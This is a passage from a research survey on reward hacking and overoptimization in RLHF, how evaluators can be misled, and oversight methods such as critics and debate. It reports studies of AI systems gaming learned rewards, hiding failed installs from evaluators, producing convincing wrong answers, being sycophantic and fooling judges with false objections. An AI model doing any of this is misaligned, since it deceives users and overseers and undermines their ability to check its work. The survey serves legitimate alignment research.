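A likely reason for the rallies is that a beginner at Pong loses almost every point. Early clips show many missed balls and few points won, so a reward model fitted to them learns mainly that missing the ball is bad. Careless judgement can't explain the rallies, because the comparisons came from the simulated evaluator, which makes no mistakes.

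*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested more directly what happens when feedback stops, using nine games. The policies first imitated expert players, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly simulated. The researchers froze the reward model from a successful run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside its reward model, although having a good reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the game score collapsed while the reward model's output rose dramatically.

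When the reward model keeps learning, evaluators can mark an exploit as bad once it appears often enough in the clips. Even then, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

So ordinary training on an Atari game can break a learned reward, and new comparisons can repair it. This supports the defenders' emphasis on repeated feedback. It also means that the reward model may withstand little optimization on its own, and that much of its robustness comes from the evaluator who keeps correcting it.

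### Measuring where the reward breaks

In Atari, the game score shows when a policy starts to exploit the learned reward. Written answers have no such score, and having people judge them at every level of optimization would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained in place of human judges, and treated its output as the true, or "gold", reward.

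The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $n$ answers to a prompt from the model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000.

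With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization raises the gold reward, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy.

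Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1 in the first formula. At $d = 2$ the gold reward is $2 \times 0.8$, or 1.6. It peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and is back to zero at $d = 10$. Past that point the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized at all, although the proxy's score keeps rising. (These coefficients only make the arithmetic easy. To reach $d = 5$, best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt.)

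With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the second formula, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.39. The formula is probably wrong very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers found both formulas by trying out different ones on their data, so a good fit to that same data would be weak evidence for either. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because they chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

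### Why more optimization makes answers worse

Random error in the proxy wouldn't be enough to make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold reward, but on average by only half as much as the proxy score.

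The gold reward falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good in itself. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

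They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose. A policy that could do so might not follow these curves.

### What moves the peak

As the proxy grew in size, $\beta$ shrank smoothly, while for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ stayed about the same. In the second example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.72$ to $d = 4.48$, or from 7 to 20 nats of KL divergence, and raises the highest gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

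More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Four times as much data gave substantially better results, but going through the same data four times made no difference. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although the researchers say that this contradicts some of their other findings.

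When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly equal. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimization. The similarity is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner, but they tried only two sizes.

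The result on KL penalties is less encouraging. In these experiments, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one at the same KL divergence, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point earlier. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can stop a policy before its gold reward starts to fall, but it doesn't let the policy move any further before that happens. The developer still has to choose the right penalty strength, and outside an experiment like this one has no gold reward curve to guide that choice.

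Fresh comparisons look more promising. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what happens if a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. The final gold reward is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, four stages would move the peak from $d = 2.72$ to $d = 10.9$. At $d = 7.39$, where optimizing against a single reward model has lost the whole gain, the gold reward would be 5.1. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The researchers expect the calculation to fail when the stages become very short. The result makes it plausible that repeated feedback allows a policy to be optimized considerably further, although the gold reward still eventually falls for any fixed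 number of stages.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than the ones in the dataset.

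The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted it about as well. Weakly constrained runs often performed best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse as they trained on the rest.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO, one of the related methods. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap in implied reward between the two answers is a fixed size, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

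When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, the models still overoptimized, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. They also measured how accurately the reward implied by each policy predicted which answer people preferred. For DPO, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore train well past the point where summary quality peaks without noticing.

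### How far more comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and prove it for a simplified model of training. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of gold reward among possible answers, and $p$ the chance that a given answer is suitable for a given prompt. The gain in average gold reward over the starting policy is then at most

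$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first quantity in the braces limits any policy, even one with a perfect reward model. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of its starting point can shift only a limited amount of probability towards the best answers. If rewards are normally distributed, this shift raises the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and about $2pM$ of those suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no evidence that any other answer is better than average, so the policy can at best pick the best of the suitable answers in the data. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the mean.

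Suppose that every answer suits every prompt, so $p = 1$, and that $K$ is too large to matter. The gain is then at most $3.9\sigma$ with a thousand comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. The KL divergence worth using also grows slowly, from 7.6 nats to 14.5.

The same calculation gives 10.7 nats for the 21,548 comparisons collected for *WebGPT*, not far from the 12 or so at which that team stopped optimizing after asking people to judge the results. This may be a coincidence, because $p$ was certainly below 1 and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence less efficiently than the best policy in the theorem.

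The proof assumes that every answer's reward is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Learning that one answer is good therefore gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward models are useful largely because they generalize. The proof also assumes that the starting policy is no more likely to give high-reward answers than low-reward ones, and that the team chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. It therefore doesn't cover repeated feedback, where the pairs come from a policy that earlier comparisons have improved.

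The theorem limits the gain but doesn't by itself predict a collapse. If the reward model gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, the policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward. Optimizing past the limit is then pointless but harmless on average. The falling curves in the experiments therefore suggest that real reward models are too confident about unfamiliar answers, a fault researchers might be able to reduce.

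Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy could reach, mainly by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation ($R^2$) when the labels always agreed with the gold model, and 95 to 96% when about a third of the labels had random errors.

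This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows slowly. A straight line in $M$ fitted badly, with an $R^2$ of about 50%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because $\ln M$ without the root did almost as well in most tests and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The researchers haven't tried the formula on human preferences or on policies they trained.

### Rewards that no policy can exploit

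All these curves eventually turn down. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a proxy could be safe to optimize, however strongly it is optimized. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the true reward for those two rooms is twice as high. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. Whenever this proxy gives one set of clean rooms a higher score than another, the true reward for that set is at least as high.

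But the second proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, is worth 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policy can mix its actions in any proportions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't change this. But if the choice is limited to a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is at least one unhackable proxy outside these two kinds.

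They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. They also call their own definition arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot could in theory solve climate change instead, earning a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. The definition counts this pair of rewards as hackable, even though that outcome endangers no one. A hackable proxy also might never lead to hacking in practice.

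The theorem also has weaker implications for strict outer alignment than it seems to, because strict outer alignment concerns only the policies that are optimal for the training objective. Suppose a proxy gives one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom and 0.1 for the kitchen. This proxy is hackable, but a robot that fully maximizes it still cleans all three rooms. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that every increase in the learned reward is an improvement, which developers who stop training at an intermediate point would want.

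*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the earlier condition clearly too restrictive and proposes a weaker test. It argues that a good definition should apply only to reasonable proxies and should set a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition, which covers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the reference policy. If the starting model is the reference, a policy slightly past the peak of a gold curve has lost some of its gain but still does better than the reference. The curve would show that the proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy ended below zero.

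### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address the strict sense more directly. They ask how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain to stay safe when a very capable agent maximizes it. Their results cover rewards that depend only on outcomes, whether a programmer wrote them or a network learned them from comparisons.

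They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of two policies that know nothing about what people want. One is an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward. It would do everything it could to rearrange the world, probably into something disastrous.

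Their theorem says that a safe reward must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times D$$

bits of information about people's preferences. $D$ measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might find itself in, that it could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. In a complicated world this chance is tiny. The reward therefore has to identify a long list of good outcomes, because nobody knows in advance which of them will be possible.

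Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the value of an arbitrary goal, allowing for its variation, is 0.01. $D$ is then about 2.3 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so using comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million of them, around a hundred times as many as *WebGPT* used. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need much more information. Their example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

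However, a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model gets information from what people have written about their values as well as from comparisons, and both count towards the total.

The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. A second version assumes that outcomes fall into groups of equal value, with perfect generalization within a group and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the agent would still need a very large amount of information, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. But people's concepts also connect outcomes that look different. A reward model that has learned that injuring people is bad can apply this in a kitchen, a power station or a hospital. If reward models generalize well in this way, they may need far less information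 than the theorem suggests. Marklund and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

They also prove an encouraging result for weaker optimization, called Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on a reward's information, an agent can do better than an uninformed policy by optimizing some reward within that limit gently enough. (The theorem assumes that some uninformed policies turn out better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain.) The two results fit the two senses of outer alignment. If the first theorem's assumptions are roughly right, a fixed reward probably can't be safe under unlimited optimization in a complicated world. A reward with very little information can still be useful under limited optimization, though the second theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimization.

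### Learned and hand-written rewards under equal pressure

For outer alignment in the bounded sense, the practical finding is that a learned reward withstands only so much optimization, and that developers can raise this limit with larger reward models and more comparisons. Fresh comparisons should also raise it. But the limits measured with gold models are best cases. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition, so the curves show only how far the proxy departs from its evaluator. They name this as the main limitation of their work, since real evaluators can choose answers that merely appear to match what they want. If people make such mistakes, answers may start getting worse before the evaluators' ratings do.

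None of these experiments tests the claim that learned rewards withstand more optimization than hand-written ones. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of reward, but they also measured success by the hand-written reward, so they couldn't have detected a policy exploiting it. Ibarz and colleagues note that policies can exploit hard-coded rewards too, but they tested only learned ones, by freezing them and training policies against them. Skalse and colleagues describe another team's study, which deliberately used imperfect rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. By their account, that study used only hand-written rewards.

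A fair comparison of hand-written and learned rewards would need a task whose true reward is known to the researchers but hidden from the programmer and the evaluators. The programmer would write a formula from a short description of the task, and the evaluators would compare clips using the same description. The researchers would then train the same policy on each reward, with the same algorithm, until the true reward fell. The algorithm would have to be the same because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement. The result would still depend on how long the programmer worked on the formula and how many clips the evaluators compared.

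## Whether evaluators can tell good behaviour from behaviour that looks good

Preference-based training depends on tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. In 2017 OpenAI found that evaluators watching through a camera could not reliably judge whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easy to estimate.

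The fix improved the evaluators' judgments. The learning didn't need fixing, since the reward model had correctly predicted that evaluators would approve of the clip. The fix was simple because somebody noticed that the hand was empty, and a visual cue was enough to show this to everyone else.

Better pictures won't always let evaluators tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good. Evaluators may be unable to see some of what a system does, or may see it all but have no time to check it. They may also prefer a wrong answer because it matches their own views.

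### When evaluators see only part of what happens

AI assistants now search the web and run commands in the background, so the people who rate them often see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a policy in this situation. It assumes that evaluators guess what happened from what they can see and prefer the behaviour they expect to be better, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to evaluators on average.

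In one example, an assistant has to install some software, and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. A success is worth 8, a failure with a visible error −5, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't find out about it. If the evaluator suspects a hidden failure behind one silent log in ten, a silent log looks as if it is worth −0.6. The averages are:

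| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, with errors visible | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide its errors, even though users would be better off seeing them. The incentive disappears only if the evaluator suspects that more than five in six logs showing no error come from hidden failures, because the evaluator would otherwise have no reason to rate such a log below one that shows an error.

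Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a policy wins more approval by making evaluators overestimate it. Suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite problem. If they take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, it may learn to print a long log that nobody wants to read. The researchers call this overjustification, because the policy does worse work to avoid being underrated. They prove that the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these faults if it isn't truly the best policy and the best policy doesn't look best to evaluators. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The result also covers DPO.

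Training could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the installation example, a success looks the same with or without hidden errors, so even unlimited comparisons can't reveal the separate value of each. The correction also requires knowing what each evaluator believes about events they didn't see, which would be very hard to establish for thousands of lines of logs.

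### Approval of wrong answers after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested evaluators who had the evidence but little time. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve competition problems.

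The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with programming experience for the second. Readers had three minutes per question, far less than the ten minutes *WebGPT*'s contractors averaged per comparison. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

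For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Instead they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another. The results before and after RLHF were:

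| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't making less effort, since programmers evaluating the code spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

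Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but programs like it typically failed the evaluator's first test.

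The reading results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding convincing but couldn't check whether they were true. Training also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and persuasion was almost the only way left to raise its reward.

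Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the problems with missing information but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

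They found a milder form of the problem in the programming task. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the other reading experiment, or repeat any of the human evaluations. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything either. But the 2024 paper presents its training setup as standard practice and doesn't mention these limits.

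The human measurements still stand, but they support a narrower claim, that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to answer correctly. When that information is available, the policy may learn to be right instead. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this, because a model trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. A reward model trained on judgements that nobody can check might be in much the same position as one that never saw the passage.

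### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarizes the early evidence from Sharma and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that five leading AI assistants were sycophantic in various writing tasks. Their human preference data also tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

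In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite an account in which OpenAI attributed such a change to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has led deployed systems to mislead people, but say that training on paid evaluators' judgements is importantly different.

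Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They reason that this person may prefer the answer that confirms what they already believe, while a separate evaluator is less likely to share that person's mistaken beliefs. An independent evaluator might still choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder.

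Their main result explains how a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Evaluators prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives agreement a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all corrections do too, the policy that maximizes the standard objective has these odds of agreeing:

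$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{1-P_{\text{after}}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}\; e^{0.41/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The policy agrees 27% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 94% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. But if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, agreement may stay rare even after a large increase in the odds.

How strongly evaluators prefer one answer to the other also matters. Suppose 55% of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% do in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log odds of preferring it are slightly below zero. If the reward model fits these choices exactly, mild optimization will make the policy slightly less sycophantic. Strong optimization could still make it more sycophantic if a few agreeing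 answers have very high rewards.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions that included a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

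A further test used best-of-n sampling to measure the effect of optimization. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing among more answers made agreement more common. On the other prompts, it made agreement less common. This is good evidence that the reward causes the change, because the rest of the system stayed the same. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO, which fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause as well.

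The experiment doesn't establish that human preferences made the reward models favour agreement. Evaluators might have preferred the corrections while the reward models failed to detect that the corrections were right. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare evaluators' original choices between the same kinds of answers with the scores given by reward models trained on those choices.

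Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty (0.41 in the example) whenever the policy agrees with a false belief. They haven't tested how this affects the model's other abilities. Anyone using it would also have to know which beliefs are false and build a detector for agreement that the policy can't learn to evade.

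### Helping evaluators find mistakes

The usual reply to these problems is scalable oversight, meaning methods that help evaluators judge work they couldn't judge well unaided. Jan Leike argued in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), that judging work should be easier than producing it, and that evaluating an AI assistant's advice about the work should be easier still. For example, finding a bug in a long program may take hours, but somebody who is told where to look may confirm it in a minute.

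While at OpenAI, Leike's team trained a language model to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded their changes, and the team then used RLHF to train the critic to point out such flaws. The critic missed fewer inserted bugs than an ordinary ChatGPT model, but this was an easy test because the bugs resembled those used in training.

The team also measured whether critiques helped people tell working programs from faulty ones. Evaluators couldn't run the code, but the researchers could check their answers against existing tests. People who had the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would have a clearer effect.

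Another approach is to train a system to write answers that are easier to check. In a game called checkability training, one model tried to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another tried to produce convincing wrong solutions, and a smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The first two models both earned reward for convincing the smaller model.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As checkability training went on, people became more accurate and needed less time. When the researchers trained a solver only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. A system can therefore get better at a task while its work gets harder to check. Checkability training avoided this, but the solver ended up much less accurate than it could have been. The training also used problems with known answers, which developers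 wouldn't have for the tasks where they need the most help.

### Debate

Early experiments with debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that results were inconsistent once judges had the same information as the debaters. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from showing judges evidence they lacked. Debate would have to do more than supply missing evidence to help judges who can see the evidence but can't assess it.

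Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model saw the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge heard only the proposer defend its solution.

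The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
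| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No clear change |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No clear change |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This helps training because giving a wrong solution high reward teaches the policy to repeat the mistake.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions, and judges checked the solutions much less often after a critique, tending to summarize the disagreement instead. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable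 difference to the judge.

Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 assigned to defend opposing claims.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group, one copy argued for an assigned claim and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy in this group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This second arrangement is meant to imitate ordinary RLHF, where the evaluator hears only from the system being judged.

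This is encouraging, but the two groups started with different levels of accuracy. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, the first group's accuracy would still have risen to 50%. Judges finished only 7.6 points above that. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the result does not statistically support this claim.

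Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve than people who started out wrong.

Even if a judge makes better decisions in a single debate, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained one model to play both solver and critic. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic's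 was the remaining share.

When the judge saw only the solution, the policy's reward kept rising even after its accuracy began to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the policy kept most of its improvement. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training directly on the correct answers. The stability may be more useful than the higher peak, since a team without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

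This success required a word limit on critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for difficult explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate would probably lead debaters to exploit the judge by default. They also report that Wells and colleagues, who used easier mathematics problems, got more accurate solvers but critics that fooled the judge with false objections.

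Kenton and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a reward during training, but the judge was an AI model and the task was mathematics. Carro and colleagues tested people on factual claims, but without training the debaters to win. Researchers still need to train debaters against human judges on difficult work and test whether those judges remain accurate.

### When nobody can check the answer

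In all of these experiments, the researchers had checkable answers, which they hid from the judges and used to measure how often the judges were right. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their result extends to tasks without checkable answers. Their condition for using debate is also hard to test on those tasks, because a team needs reliable answers to show that the critic is better than the judge.

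For some tasks, researchers can ask experts to check the work of less skilled evaluators. Leike points out that this is impossible when no available expert can do better, and gives alignment research as an example. A proposal may be mistaken in a way that nobody recognises, and there may be no experiment that would settle the question quickly.

Teams could hope that training on judgements people can make will carry over to the harder cases. Leike reports an experiment in which a small language model supplied labels for training a larger one. The larger model clearly outperformed the small one on several ordinary language tasks, but hardly outperformed it at predicting human preferences. He takes this as some evidence that plain RLHF won't keep working once systems know more than their evaluators, though people and small language models may make quite different mistakes.

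He also suggests a test in which researchers insert a flaw into an answer, so that it is very probably worse, and measure how often evaluators prefer the original. This doesn't require anyone to know whether the original is right. Researchers can train a second model to insert flaws that are as serious and as hard to notice as possible.

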